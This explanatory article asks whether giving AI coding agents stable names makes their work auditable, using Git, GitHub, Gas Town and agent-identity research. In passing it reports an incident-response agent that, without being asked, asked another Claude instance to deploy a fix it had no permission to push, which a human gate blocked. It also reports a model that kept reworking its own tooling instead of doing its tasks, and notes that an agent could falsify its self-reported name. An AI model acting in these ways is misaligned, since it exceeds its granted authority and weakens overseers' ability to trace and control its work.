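# Does Requiring AI Coding Agents to Be Named and Identifiable Make Their Work Easier to Audit?

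## What auditing the work of many coding agents involves

A coding agent is an AI model running in software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Developers now often run several at once under an orchestrator, an agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results. Auditing this work means using records to establish what the agents did, who authorized it and how it was checked. Some developers try to make this easier by giving every agent a stable name, which it keeps from one job to the next, and a few also treat the agent as a member of the team. Others prefer a plain identifier, a separate account for each agent, or a link to the saved record of the work. Still others would record only the person responsible.

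### A defect with six agents behind it

Suppose Ruth, a developer at a company that sells concert tickets, asks an orchestrator to let customers pay in euros as well as pounds. The orchestrator divides the job among four worker agents. One changes the price calculation, one the checkout page and one the refund code, while the fourth writes tests. A review agent reads the combined result and requests a correction, which the refund worker makes. The change goes live on Thursday. By Monday the company has refunded several hundred customers the wrong amount, because the new code rounds each ticket's price separately instead of rounding the total once.

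An engineer who had no part in the work now has to find out how this happened. She would ask:

1. Which agent wrote the faulty lines?
2. In which session (one continuous run of an agent, with its own working context) did it write them, and from what instructions?
3. On whose authority did it act?
4. Who decided to accept the change?
5. What checks ran on the exact version that went live?

The answers matter because they lead to different repairs. If the orchestrator instructed the refund worker to round each ticket, the fault lies in how the orchestrator hands out work, and replacing the worker with a better one won't fix it. If the late correction introduced the rounding, the auditor needs to find out whether anyone looked at the code again afterward. If the tests never ran on the final version, that explains how the defect went undetected, whoever wrote it. Ruth may not be able to help,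 because she only typed one sentence on Tuesday and read a summary on Thursday.

Memory becomes a less reliable guide as the number of code changes rises. In its account of rebuilding its source control, Anthropic (2026) reports an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure looks like the busiest day rather than a monthly average, because Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart as showing about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. At 30,000 a day, a change is merged roughly every three seconds. Most of that code comes from agents. Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, says the company's model, Claude, writes about 80% of it.

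### From commit to merge

Most teams keep their code in Git, a program that stores every version of a project, and propose changes on a hosting site such as GitHub. Each step leaves a record, but the evidence supporting these records varies considerably.

A change starts as a commit, a saved set of code changes with an author, a time and a message. In Git's documentation, the author is the person who wrote the code, and the committer is the person who put it into Git. Both fields come from the `user.name` and `user.email` settings on the local machine. Environment variables override those settings, according to Git's configuration guide. Whoever runs the commit command can also use an option to name any author. According to the guide, the name is conventionally a personal name, and a different setting is used for authentication credentials.

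So when the refund worker runs on Ruth's laptop and commits its code, Git writes "Ruth" in both fields unless somebody has configured it otherwise, and it does the same for the other three workers. GitHub then links each commit to a user by matching the commit's email address to an account, according to GitHub's *Troubleshooting commits*, so Ruth's profile appears beside work she never saw. The wrong link gives nobody access to the repository, so it is a minor security problem, but it can seriously mislead an auditor who takes the author field as evidence of who wrote the code.

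The next record is the pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes, on which GitHub also keeps the reviews and approvals. The name on a pull request is better verified than the name on a commit, because GitHub checks a login before it accepts the request. But this check shows only that the request came with Ruth's login. If the orchestrator was using that login, the pull request also names Ruth, and it looks more authoritative than the commit.

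When a reviewer approves a change, GitHub stores the state of the diff (the line-by-line difference between the old code and the new), according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. This record is valuable because it shows what the reviewer accepted. A later push cancels the approval only if an optional setting is on. With the setting off, a developer can push code that differs from what the reviewer approved, as the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) warns in *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*. In Ruth's case, the refund worker's correction could have gone live under an approval given to the earlier code. A team can also require approval of the latest push from someone other than the person who made it. That rule is optional too, and by default people with admin permissions can bypass all of these rules.

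Checks are automated jobs, such as running the tests. According to GitHub's *About status checks*, they run for each push, and their results appear next to individual commits. This is close to what the auditor wants, but the results can be misleading. GitHub marks a job it skips as "Success", even if the team requires that check, according to GitHub's *Status checks*. Anyone with write access can also set the state of any check, unless the team has tied that check to a particular app.

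An auditor also needs to know which version of the code the checks ran on. Under GitHub's "loose" setting, a branch can merge without being up to date with the main line of code. The tests may have passed on Ruth's branch as it stood on Wednesday, while the code that went live also contained changes her colleagues merged on Thursday morning. The "strict" setting, which is the default once a team requires checks, prevents this. A merge queue also prevents it, by rerunning the required checks on the change combined with the latest main line and any pull requests already waiting.

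The merge itself can remove detail. Many teams use a squash merge, which turns all the commits in a pull request into one new commit on the main line. An auditor who looks only at the main line finds a single commit under Ruth's name for the work of four agents. The separate commits are still on the pull request, but they are under Ruth's name too.

On some teams, a change can be merged without any person approving it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes the review process on the team that builds Anthropic's coding agent. Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. Every pull request then goes through compulsory tests, a bug review by several agents and a separate security review. A classifier rates the risk and sets the number of required human approvals at zero, one or two, although some parts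 of the code always need a person's approval. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author.

Under such a system, a change may be accepted without anyone approving it, because a classifier put it in the lowest tier. The auditor then needs the classifier's inputs and the rule in force that day, rather than an approver's name. Clinton reports that Anthropic keeps similar records, logging every approval with the signals and reasoning behind it, and that people review a sample weighted towards risky changes.

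### What "identifiable" can mean

People who want agents to be identifiable may have any of several things in mind. The refund worker could have all of these at once:

| Kind of identity | For the refund worker | What an auditor learns | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal name | "Oscar" | Which worker, if no other has the name | Anyone can reuse it |
| Role label | `refund-worker` | What job the agent had | Many sessions share it |
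| Session identifier | A long random string | Which run, and where to find its records | Worthless if the records are gone |
| Model version | The vendor's name and release number | Which model produced the code | All four workers may run the same one |
| Account | A GitHub user set up for agents | Which login the action came through | Several agents may share it |
| Credential | A key issued to this worker alone | That a holder of the key acted | Other software may have had the key |

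Names, roles, session identifiers and model versions are usually self-reported. The agent or its software writes them into the record, and nothing independently checks them. An account with a credential gives an authenticated identity, because the system checks the credential before accepting an action. Neither is enough alone. A key that belongs only to the refund worker is good evidence that this agent committed the code, but it doesn't show what the orchestrator told the agent to do.

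The other distinction, which arguments about naming often blur, is between having an identifier and the style of that identifier. `refund-worker-3` and "Oscar from Payments" are equally easy to search for, and either can stay with a worker across sessions. Tools for running many agents at once, such as Gas Town, build naming schemes on that kind of persistence. But "Oscar from Payments" is also an example of human-like framing, which presents an agent as a colleague or employee through a personal name, a job title or a place on the organisation chart. Traceability, the ability to follow links from a change back to the session, instruction and person behind it, is a reason to want a unique and lasting label, whether that is a personal name or a serial number. The worry that people will trust or blame Oscar as they would a workmate is an argument against human-like framing, not against identifiers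 in general.

### A published definition of auditability

The position paper *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest definition of auditability for agents and distinguishes it from accountability and auditing, two terms often confused with it. Accountability is the goal, which an organisation reaches when an auditor can tell whether the system followed the rules and, if it broke one, who or what was responsible. Auditing is the process of finding this out. A system is auditable if it "produces, preserves, and exposes enough trustworthy evidence" for an auditor to do so.

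The definition of auditability is based on what a finished audit has to contain. Nian and colleagues write the verdict as *V* = (*s*, *c*, *ν*, *r*, *σ*), where *s* is the action under audit, *c* is its context, *ν* is the finding (comply or violate) under a stated policy, *r* is the responsible component or chain of components, and *σ* is whatever protects the record against tampering. For the ticket company, *s* might be the commit that introduced the rounding, and *c* might be the fact that the commit was a correction made after review. Each element has its own measures, such as the fraction of relevant actions that appear in the record, or the fraction with a complete chain of responsibility. A run of the system counts as auditable, relative to a given set of policies, when the measures pass thresholds that the organisation has chosen.

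Auditability is therefore a matter of degree and depends on which rules someone wants to check. Whoever sets the thresholds must still make the hardest practical choice, which is how complete the record has to be. The most useful proposition for the naming question concerns missing fields. If a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, nobody can decide from that record whether the system complied, however many events it holds.

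Suppose the ticket company has a rule that an agent can't review a change it helped write. The default Git and GitHub records have no field for the agent and only repeat the name "Ruth", so an auditor can't tell from them whether this change followed the rule. Keeping more of the same records wouldn't help. Adding a field with an identifier for the agent, even just a string of digits, would fix this if the entries are accurate and no two agents share a value.

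For accuracy, Ruth's auditor also needs to know whether she can trust the evidence, which her list of five questions leaves out. Nian and colleagues grade a record's protection, from weakest to strongest, as none, append-only, hash-chained or digitally signed. In a hash-chained record, each entry depends mathematically on the one before, so later alterations show. Git commits already form such a chain. It guards against someone changing the author field afterwards, but not against a name that was wrong when the commit was made, which is the normal case with coding agents.

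Of the things an auditor needs to know, responsibility is the one that good logging records least well. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent A that delegates a task to an agent B, which then calls an outside service. A log that shows only B's call identifies the immediate executor but not where the task originated. They also report on Aegis, a layer that intercepts each action before it runs and writes a signed record of it. Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, which is trivial compared with the seconds a model takes to respond, so delay is a poor reason not to keep such records. But even these records identified only the immediate executor and its session, not the full chain of delegation above them.

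Something close to the A-and-B example has happened at Anthropic. An incident-response agent there had permission to write documents, post in company channels and read production logs, but not to deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, Clinton recounts, the agent messaged another Claude instance over Slack, unprompted, and asked it to push the fix, since that instance could write code. A human review gate caught the attempt. If the fix had gone through, a record of who wrote the code would have correctly identified the second agent, but an auditor who checked only that record would have missed the first agent's request, which caused the change.

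### For and against required naming

One argument for requiring names is that the default settings lose information. They record Ruth's four workers as one author, and, as Nian and colleagues point out, reconstructing events later cannot add fields that nobody captured. A label takes a line or two of configuration. If it is stable, the auditor who finds the rounding error can look up the same worker's other commits, which is probably the most useful thing to do once the refunds are right. Voluntary labels would help less, because they are likely to be missing from the hurried or oddly configured runs that later need an audit. Clinton would go further than naming and give every agent a single-purpose identity with the minimum permissions for its job. Anthropic logs every automated approval, tool call and message between agents so that it can attribute any decision afterwards.

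However, a name helps with only the easiest of the auditor's questions, which is who wrote the code. The auditor still has to find out what instructions and authority Oscar had, who accepted its work and how the work was checked. Even the name may not identify a particular agent, because Oscar in March and Oscar in June can have different models and instructions and share only the label, so a string of errors under that name need not be a pattern. Any process that can commit can also write "Oscar". A requirement might therefore leave a company with every commit labelled but no way to trace the work beyond the label. The company also cannot hold Oscar to account for damage, and an inquiry that ends with Oscar may let off the person who set six agents to work and approved the result from a summary. The Claude Code team puts that responsibility on people with a slogan that Wang quotes, "You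 land it, you own it". Critics of required naming would rather see effort go into that rule and into a session identifier that leads to the transcript, the saved record of the session's messages, commands and tool results. There the auditor could read what the orchestrator actually told the refund worker about rounding.

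## Giving agents stable names

The most fully developed scheme for naming coding agents comes from Gas Town, a program for running many of them at once, which software engineer Steve Yegge released in January 2026. In *Welcome to Gas Town*, Yegge (2026) writes that when he used 20 to 30 agents at a time, work got lost and it was hard to track which agent was doing what. Gas Town gives each agent a name that stays the same across runs and records the agent's work history under that name.

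### How the name gets into the records

A Gas Town name is a path, like the path to a file. If Ruth's company used Gas Town and called its project `tickets`, the names would look like this:

| Role | Name | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor | `mayor` | Takes requests from the user and hands out work across all projects |
| Witness | `tickets/witness` | Watches the project's workers and gets stuck ones moving |
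| Refinery | `tickets/refinery` | Merges finished work into the main line of code |
| Crew | `tickets/crew/joe` | Long-lived agent that the user names and works with directly |
| Polecat | `tickets/polecats/toast` | Worker that Gas Town starts when there is a task for it |

The name `tickets/polecats/toast` in a log identifies the project, the kind of agent and the particular worker. Gas Town's agents also use these names as addresses when they send each other mail. The mail system builds on an idea from an earlier tool, Jeffrey Emanuel's MCP Agent Mail, as Yegge explains in *The Future of Coding Agents*. Because the names are useful for more than auditing, they are more likely to be there when someone needs to audit the work.

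When Gas Town starts a worker, it puts the worker's name in the environment variable `BD_ACTOR`, a setting that every program the worker runs can read. According to Gas Town's *Agent Identity and Attribution*, the name then goes into three kinds of record.

The first is the commit, where Gas Town sets Git's author name to the agent's name and the author's email address to the human owner's. A commit by toast would list its author as `tickets/polecats/toast <ruth@example.com>`. This improves on Git's default settings, under which all four of Ruth's workers appeared as Ruth, and it needs no new field.

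The name also goes into Gas Town's task records, called beads. Each bead has an ID, a description, a status, and the names of the agent that created it and the agent that last changed it. The name also goes into an event log, where each entry has a time, a type of event and the agent responsible. When joe assigns a task to toast, the entry contains both names and the task's ID.

The owner's email address stays the same whichever agent did the work. This follows the principle in Gas Town's documentation, "Agents execute. Humans own." Toast's commits would have toast's name in the author field, but Ruth's email address would still link them to Ruth's GitHub profile. An auditor could then tell who owns the work, but not whether the owner has read it. Yegge reports that Gas Town itself grew by 2,000 commits in 17 days, and admits he has never looked at the code.

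### What an auditor can look up

With these records, the engineer investigating Ruth's refunds could list all of toast's commits with an ordinary Git search on the author's name. Git treats the search text as a pattern, so a search for joe also finds joel. Gas Town's own audit command can list everything any agent did in the `tickets` project, or everything polecats did in all projects, and can limit the results by date.

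Gas Town's documentation gives four reasons for wanting this:

- Debugging: "The AI broke it" is no help to anyone until they know which AI.
- Quality tracking: a team can't improve what it doesn't measure.
- Compliance: auditors ask who approved a piece of code.
- Performance management: some agents are better than others at certain tasks.

Debugging is the most convincing of these. Suppose Git shows that toast wrote the faulty rounding. The event log shows that the Mayor gave toast the refund task on Wednesday, and the task's description contains at least some of the instructions. The auditor can now trace a line of code to another agent's request, a step that Nian and colleagues found missing even from signed logs. She can do this because the same name appears in all three kinds of record. If the worker appeared as toast in the commits but as process 4471 in the event log, the name would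 be far less useful, however memorable.

This trail has gaps. The auditor could trace a commit to its task through the name of the branch (the separate line of development on which toast worked), since Gas Town builds that name from the worker's name, the task's ID and a time. But the Refinery deletes the shared copy of the branch after merging, so she may have to work out from the times which task toast was working on.

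The agent that wrote the final lines may also not be the one that made the mistake. If toast's changes conflict with the main branch, Gas Town can assign another polecat, such as shadow, to rework them. An auditor who finds shadow's name on the rounding code might be looking at an error that shadow copied from toast.

Compliance is a weaker reason for stable names than it looks. The fields in Gas Town's identity scheme record who wrote a commit, who created or changed a task and who owns the work, but none records an approval. The documentation's example compliance queries find everyone who changed a file in the last 90 days and everything one agent changed since a given date, which is useful but only covers authorship. To find out who accepted the refund code, the auditor would have to look at the pull request or at whatever checks the Refinery ran before merging.

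Quality tracking and performance management both require comparing named workers. This is difficult because the comparison depends on what each name refers to and how many tasks each worker has done.

### How far to trust the name

Gas Town's documentation explains how to override the name for testing. After a user runs `export BD_ACTOR="gastown/crew/debug"`, the next task they create is recorded as the work of `debug`. The command needs no password, and a coding agent with command-line access can run it as easily as a person can. The name is therefore self-reported. It is good evidence of which worker Gas Town was supposed to start, but a worker with a reason to hide could change it.

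Most wrong names will probably be accidental. A program passes its environment variables on to any program it starts, so if joe launches a second agent from its own command line, without going through Gas Town, the second agent's commits will carry joe's name. A person who opens joe's terminal and fixes something by hand will also commit under joe's name.

It is also unclear whether a crew name refers to an agent or a person. Yegge's launch post describes the crew as coding agents, and the identity documentation treats `gastown/crew/joe` as an agent. But in the README for version 1.0.0, Gas Town (2026) describes a crew member as the user's personal workspace for hands-on work, and tells new users to create one under their own name. At the ticket company, `tickets/crew/ruth` could mean an agent that Ruth directs or Ruth herself, so an auditor can't tell from that label whether a person wrote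 a line of code.

Records can reveal some naming mistakes. Gas Town keeps the name for tasks and the name for commits in separate variables, so a user who overrides only the task name will produce, for example, tasks under `debug` and commits under `joe`. An auditor who compares the two will at least see that something is wrong.

Gas Town also has a stricter mode for workers that run inside containers, which are isolated environments on the same or another machine. A relay program accepts a worker's requests only if the worker presents a certificate containing its project and name, according to Gas Town's *gt-proxy-server and gt-proxy-client*. The relay then adds the identity from the certificate to the commands that need one, as Gas Town's *Sandboxed Polecat Execution* describes. This authenticates the worker's name for those commands, but not in a commit's author field, which is still text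 that Git wrote inside the container.

### Names in other tools

Other tools choose names differently, and an auditor can learn different things from them.

hcom, a tool that lets coding agents message one another, generates short names such as luna, nova and kira. It reserves each name behind a lock, so that two agents starting at the same moment can't both take it. When the agent's session begins, hcom ties the name to the session identifier, and the same startup message also carries the location of the transcript. The name luna conveys less than `tickets/polecats/toast`, since it contains neither project nor role. But if hcom keeps the link, an auditor can go directly from luna to one particular run, which is more than she can do with toast.

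Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gives its sub-agents addresses such as `/root/agent_a`, according to *Agent Identity Stack Complete*, a blog article on the feature. The levels in a Codex path show which agent started which, rather than the project and role as in Gas Town, so an agent that `agent_a` started would be `/root/agent_a/agent_c`. In Ruth's case that would help establish authority, because the refund worker's name would show which agent had created it. However, a path is unique only within one run, so tomorrow's run can have an unrelated `/root/agent_a`. Codex already has a setting, off by default, that registers an identity for each agent, but the article lists identities that persist across sessions only as something to expect later.

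According to the same article, an orchestrator in Claude Code's agent teams writes a shared task list, and each worker claims a task by marking it with its own identifier. An auditor can then see which worker claimed which task, which is awkward to recover from Gas Town's commits. To trace a commit to its task, she would still need the commit to include a reference to the right entry on the list.

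A team could record a lasting name, a line of descent, a session and a task for every commit. Separate fields would probably work better than one long name, because the four items change at different times.

### What the name refers to after a few months

Yegge's rule is that "an agent is not a session". A session ends when it fills the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), when it crashes, or when the agent hands over between steps of a task. Gas Town then starts another session under the same name. In one example from the documentation, a worker completes a five-step task in three sessions, all of which count as the same polecat. Gas Town compares this to employees who clock in and out.

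Unlike an employee, who remembers the previous day's work, a new session begins with only what Gas Town passes to it, such as the task, its mail and the files in its working directory. Yegge found that new sessions often couldn't locate the notes earlier sessions had left, so he added a command, `gt seance`, that reopens the old session so the new one can ask it questions. If toast's first session misread the rounding rule and its third wrote the refund code, both sessions have the same name, and an auditor needs the session identifier to tell them apart.

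Even less may carry over from one assignment to the next. Between March and June, toast keeps its name, mailbox and work history, and perhaps its directory, but its model may change. Gas Town's README lists an option that runs a single assignment on a different agent program, so toast could run Claude Code on Monday and Cursor on Tuesday. The work history doesn't retrain the model, so it can influence later work only if a later session reads it or someone uses it to decide which jobs toast gets.

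Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, have a vocabulary for this. They separate four things that people call an AI system's identity:

- the model, meaning the trained weights
- the agent, meaning a particular set-up of instructions, persona and tools
- the workload, meaning one running process
- the delegated identity, meaning authority that comes from a person or organisation

The name "toast" identifies an agent. Otsuka and colleagues point out that everything at the agent level can change, including the instructions, tools and credentials, and that none of it is unique to one agent the way a fingerprint is unique to a person. The same set-up can also run as thousands of processes at once.

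They define AI identity as a continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do, together with how confident anyone can be that the two match. By that definition, a name alone is not much of an identity. To check toast's behaviour in March against its declaration at the time, the auditor needs the instructions, tools and model version it had that month. Gas Town's path contains none of these, although she can file them under it.

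Auditors can't rely on asking an agent who it is. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a formal analysis of how such agents keep an identity, argues that an agent rebuilds its identity at each step from whatever fragments are in its context. Its account of who it is can therefore stay the same while the identity it acts on drifts. A session whose instructions name it toast will presumably answer to that name even if it has none of the guidance toast received last month.

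#### When the stated rule and the software disagree

Case (2026), in *Operational Identity*, offers a more exact way to look for trouble. The paper is about record systems in general and not about AI agents, but the method fits. A record system decides twice whether two records concern the same thing. It decides once in its stated rules, and again in the way its software handles the records. Each decision sorts the records into groups, and the groups may not match. In slightly simplified notation, a mismatch is a pair of records *r* and *s* for which

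*r* ~ *s*, but *T*(*r*) ≠ *T*(*s*)

Here *r* ~ *s* means that records *r* and *s* count as being about the same thing under the stated rules, and *T*(*r*) is how the software handles record *r*. If *r* is a commit by a named agent, *T*(*r*) could be the work history in which the software files it.

Early versions of Gas Town seem to have had this mismatch. Yegge promised in his launch post that the tasks a polecat completed would build up into a lasting record. But Gas Town's design note *Persistent Polecat Pool* lists a worker's identity, including its name and work history, among the things the software destroyed when it removed the worker. If toast made one commit before a removal and another after it, both belonged to one worker with one history under the stated rule, but the software had deleted the first part of that history. Both commits could still have the right name, time and code.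 Case's main point is that ordinary consistency checks miss this sort of problem because every individual record is correct.

The design note's proposed fix is to keep the identity permanently and let only the sessions start and end. The two published versions of Gas Town's guide to polecats, *Polecat Lifecycle*, reflect the change. In one version, there are no idle workers, a finished polecat deletes itself, and its name is "truly ephemeral" even though its identity is supposed to last. In the other, which describes reusable workers, a finished polecat goes idle and keeps its name until someone explicitly removes it.

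The first version creates the opposite danger, in which one name covers two workers. According to the launch post, Gas Town reuses polecats' names after their work merges. If toast is a name from a pool and commits show only that name, a search for toast's commits may return two workers' commits with nothing to show which worker made which. Case's test would not catch this, because it counts a failure when software splits what the rules join, but not the reverse. Combining two workers' records may be the worse error for an auditor, since it can attribute one worker's mistakes to another.

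A system that passes Case's test can also fail it later, even if the records already examined don't change. Suppose the ticket company decides in June that `refund-worker` and `payments-worker` were the same worker under an old and a new name, and records the change. The rules previously assigned the commits to two workers, but now assign them all to one. If the software still keeps two histories, it no longer matches the rules, though it did in May.

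#### Can an agent have a reputation?

Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, go further and argue that reputation can't work for language model agents at all. They say reputation requires someone who persists, whose past behaviour is a guide to future behaviour, who responds to penalties, and who can't easily be replaced. An agent consists of a model, instructions, tool permissions and memory, and changing any of these may change what it does. They favour observing agents and constraining them in advance over judging them afterwards.

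Their argument is about whether to trust an unfamiliar agent, so it is weaker inside one company. Ruth's employer chooses the model and writes the instructions, so it can log each change and start a new record after any important one. Gas Town's work history is meant to help a person or the Mayor decide who gets the next job, which doesn't require toast to care about its record. But the point about continuity still applies, because a record of success with one model is weak evidence about the next, even if the name stays the same.

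Yegge's later project, the Wasteland, is closer to what Hu and colleagues have in mind. It connects separate Gas Town installations so that one can take on work for another, and completed work earns ratings for quality and reliability. According to *Welcome to the Wasteland*, participants may not rate their own work, and they can carry their ratings from one network to another. The ban on self-rating doesn't stop a participant from earning its ratings with one model and then switching to a cheaper one.

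### Comparing workers by their records

Gas Town's documentation suggests computing each worker's completion rate, average time to finish and the number of revisions its work needed. It also suggests assigning work in the programming language Go to workers with a good record in Go. When workers share a model and instructions, however, much of the difference between their records will be due to chance.

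Suppose toast and shadow run on the same model with the same instructions, and each has an 80% chance of succeeding at any task. There is no real difference between them. Each completes 40 tasks. The standard error of the difference between their success rates (the typical size of a chance gap) is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 40) ≈ 0.089

or about 9 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the gap between two such workers will be within 1.96 times this, which is about 18 points. Gaps well short of that limit are common. In about one comparison in three, one worker will beat the other by 10 points or more. A manager who saw toast on 85% and shadow on 75% might well start sending the harder jobs to toast, and would have no good reason to.

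Now suppose that the difference is real, and that toast succeeds 90% of the time against shadow's 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, a team needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² ≈ 196

tasks for each name. With only 40 tasks each, the chance of detecting the difference is about one in four. A worker that finishes five tasks a day would take nearly six weeks to reach 196, and the comparison would be spoiled if anyone changed its model or instructions in the meantime.

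Comparing more workers produces more false differences. Twenty names, a number within the range Yegge describes, make 190 pairs. If all twenty are equally good, a test at the 5% level will still report a difference in nine or ten of those pairs. After 40 tasks each, the highest scorer will typically be about 24 points ahead of the lowest by chance alone, enough to make one look excellent and the other poor on a dashboard. A stricter test that limits the risk of any false alarm across all 190 pairs to 5% would need about 500 tasks per name, or 10,000 in all.

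Workers also get different jobs, which makes their records hard to compare even after many tasks. If the Mayor gives toast the refund code and shadow the spelling mistakes, shadow's record will look better. If the Mayor then assigns work by past success, a worker that was lucky with its first few Go tasks may keep getting them, while an equally good worker gets no chance to show its ability.

Gas Town also makes success hard to define. Yegge admits that several workers sometimes fix the same bug and that someone then has to choose one fix. The rejected fixes may also be good. The documentation treats a low number of revisions as a sign of quality, but few revisions could equally mean that nobody reviewed the code closely.

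The names are much more useful when they mark a deliberate difference between agents. Gas Town's documentation proposes naming some polecats `claude-1` and others `gpt-1`, and comparing the two groups. Ten workers per model with 40 tasks each would give 400 tasks per model, comfortably more than 196. If the Mayor assigns tasks at random, this is a decent experiment. But the team is then comparing models, and a separate field for the model version would identify them more reliably than the name, because the naming format doesn't prevent someone from running `claude-1` on a different model.

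The same reasoning affects where the auditor should look after finding toast's rounding error. If the cause stayed with toast, such as a misleading note in its mailbox or a stale file in its directory, it makes sense to check toast's other commits. If the cause is the model, or instructions that all the polecats share, shadow is just as likely to have made the same mistake, and a search under toast's name will miss it. If the Mayor gave a bad instruction, she should check the other tasks the Mayor handed out that week.

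### What became of Gas Town

Yegge (2026) reports in an author's note to *Welcome to Gas City* that he had moved all his work from Gas Town to Gas City by May 2026. Gas City is a toolkit by Julian Knutsen and Chris Sells for building systems of this kind. Other people can still use the Gas Town design, either through a Gas City package that reproduces the original or through a hosted version from the company Kilo, which Yegge notes in *Steve's Press* became generally available the same month.

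In August, Yegge explained, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that Gas Town had worked "brilliantly" with versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus up to 4.6 but "fell apart at the seams" with Opus 4.7. According to Yegge, the newer model always had "just two more things" to do, and kept adjusting Gas Town itself instead of doing real work. He mentions other problems without listing them, and does not blame the naming scheme.

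The failure is therefore not evidence against stable names. There isn't much evidence for them either, because Yegge also says that Gas Town was only ever used to build itself. Nobody has reported an outside auditor using its records to investigate something like Ruth's refunds.

The episode does show how much an agent can change while its name stays the same. The launch post assumed Opus 4.5, and two model versions later the system no longer worked for its creator. A polecat that kept its name throughout would have a work history that mixed good months with bad ones. Its average success rate would describe neither period, but sorting the same tasks by model version would show the drop at 4.7.

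## Agent credits in commits and pull requests

A team that never sets up a naming scheme like Gas Town's may still have some record of its agents, because many coding tools credit themselves in the commits they make. A commit can credit an agent in three ways:

- The author field can contain the agent's name instead of a person's.
- A person can be the author, while a line such as `Co-authored-by: Claude` at the end of the commit message credits the agent. Git users call a structured line like this a commit trailer.
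- A trailer such as `Drafted-With` can record that a person used an AI model, without calling the model an author.

The choice affects what an auditor sees first. `git blame`, the command that shows who last changed each line of a file, displays the author but not the trailers. When the engineer investigating Ruth's refunds runs it on the faulty rounding, she will see Ruth's name or the agent's, depending on which is recorded as the author.

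### Default credits in four tools

| Tool | Commit author | Credit for the agent | Account that opens the pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot's cloud agent | Copilot | Author field | Copilot's |
| Claude Code | The developer | Co-author line with the model's name | The developer's |
| Codex command-line tool | The developer | Co-author line, in recent versions | The developer's |
| Cursor | The developer or `cursoragent` | Depends on the setup | Usually the developer's |

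The last column comes from *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), a study of comments on pull requests.

Copilot has the clearest rule, though it covers only the cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs*, the agent is the author of every commit it makes, and the person who gave it the task is the co-author. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the editor Visual Studio Code, the default for adding Copilot as a co-author changed in three consecutive releases. To interpret an old commit from that editor, an auditor may need to know which release the developer had installed.

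Claude Code does the reverse, making the developer the author and the agent the co-author. In 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Code settings* listed the co-author line as on by default. According to VelvetShark's *TIL*, a developer's guide to removing the line, it was still on by default in November 2026 and now includes the model, for example "Claude Opus 5.5". Developers can turn it off with a one-line setting, and a later edition of Anthropic's settings page describes an option to replace it with other text. According to the same page, a developer's local settings override the project's, but nobody can override the settings a company manages centrally. A company could therefore make the credit compulsory in Claude Code, although a developer could still edit the message afterwards.

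Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) found in *Who Finishes the Job?* that fewer than 2% of Codex's commits in pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 had any marker of its involvement. By June 2026, Codex's command-line tool added a co-author line by default, according to *Agentic Very Much* (2026), an article for teams that use Codex. Users can set this line to any text or leave it blank. An example in *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026) credits "Codex CI" in automated pipelines and switches the credit off for exploratory work.

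Sources disagree about whether Cursor adds credits by default. The software consultancy SSW lists it among the tools that add no credit until someone sets one up. But in *Can not disable commit attribution on CLI*, the user gemyagouatc complained in 2026 that Cursor's command-line tool kept adding credits after they had turned credits off in the editor. The reply was that the editor and the command-line tool have separate settings. The complaint is better evidence about the command-line tool because it describes what the software did. A team should probably check a few of its own commits before relying on any list of defaults.

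### Ruth's commit under two conventions

Suppose the refund worker ran in Claude Code on Ruth's laptop. With the default settings, its commit would look roughly like this:

```
Author: Ruth <ruth@example.com>

    Round refunds in euros

    Co-Authored-By: Claude Opus 5.5 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

If Ruth had given the same task to Copilot's cloud agent, the names would change places:

```
Author: Copilot

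    Round refunds in euros

    Co-authored-by: Ruth <ruth@example.com>
    Agent-Logs-Url: (link to the session's log)
```

In the Claude Code version, a search for commits by Ruth returns both the refund code and everything she typed herself. To separate the two, the auditor can search the commit messages for Claude's co-author line. The auditor can also narrow the search to one model version, which would help if the errors began after an upgrade.

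In the Copilot version, an auditor can find the agent's commits by searching for Copilot in the author field. That field doesn't name Ruth, so the auditor has to search for her co-author line to find the tasks she assigned. The auditor can also use the last trailer to find the session's log.

*A Year of AI Disclosure in Critical Packages* (2026) found 17,279 commits in important open-source packages that credited an AI tool. About 73% of them declared AI assistance without listing an agent as the author, so a search of the author field alone would have missed them. Over the year to July 2026, commits declaring assistance rose from 0.08% to 4.92% of the total, while those with an agent as author started and ended at about 0.4%.

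Searching for credits takes little effort, even at a very large scale. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected 7.8 million commits from a 13-month period by searching for Claude's co-author line. The results can also be accurate. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) searched author and co-author fields for agents' names, ignoring capitalization because tools capitalize the co-author line differently. A manual check of 500 results found no mistakes, such as commits by human developers named Claude. But the check covered only commits the search had found, so it can't show how many the search missed.

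The person's credit is harder to interpret than the agent's, and it is not good evidence that the person approved the work. On a Copilot commit, "Co-authored-by: Ruth" means that Ruth assigned the task. SSW advises developers to add themselves as co-authors to show that they reviewed and approved an agent's work, but it also supplies a script that adds the developer's name to commits automatically, so the line could appear on code that Ruth never opened.

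### Credits on the pull request

Some credits appear on the pull request instead of the commit. Claude Code can add "Generated with Claude Code" to the description, and some agents use branch names that start with `copilot/` or `codex/`. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* used marks like these to find agents' pull requests, including those opened under a developer's own account.

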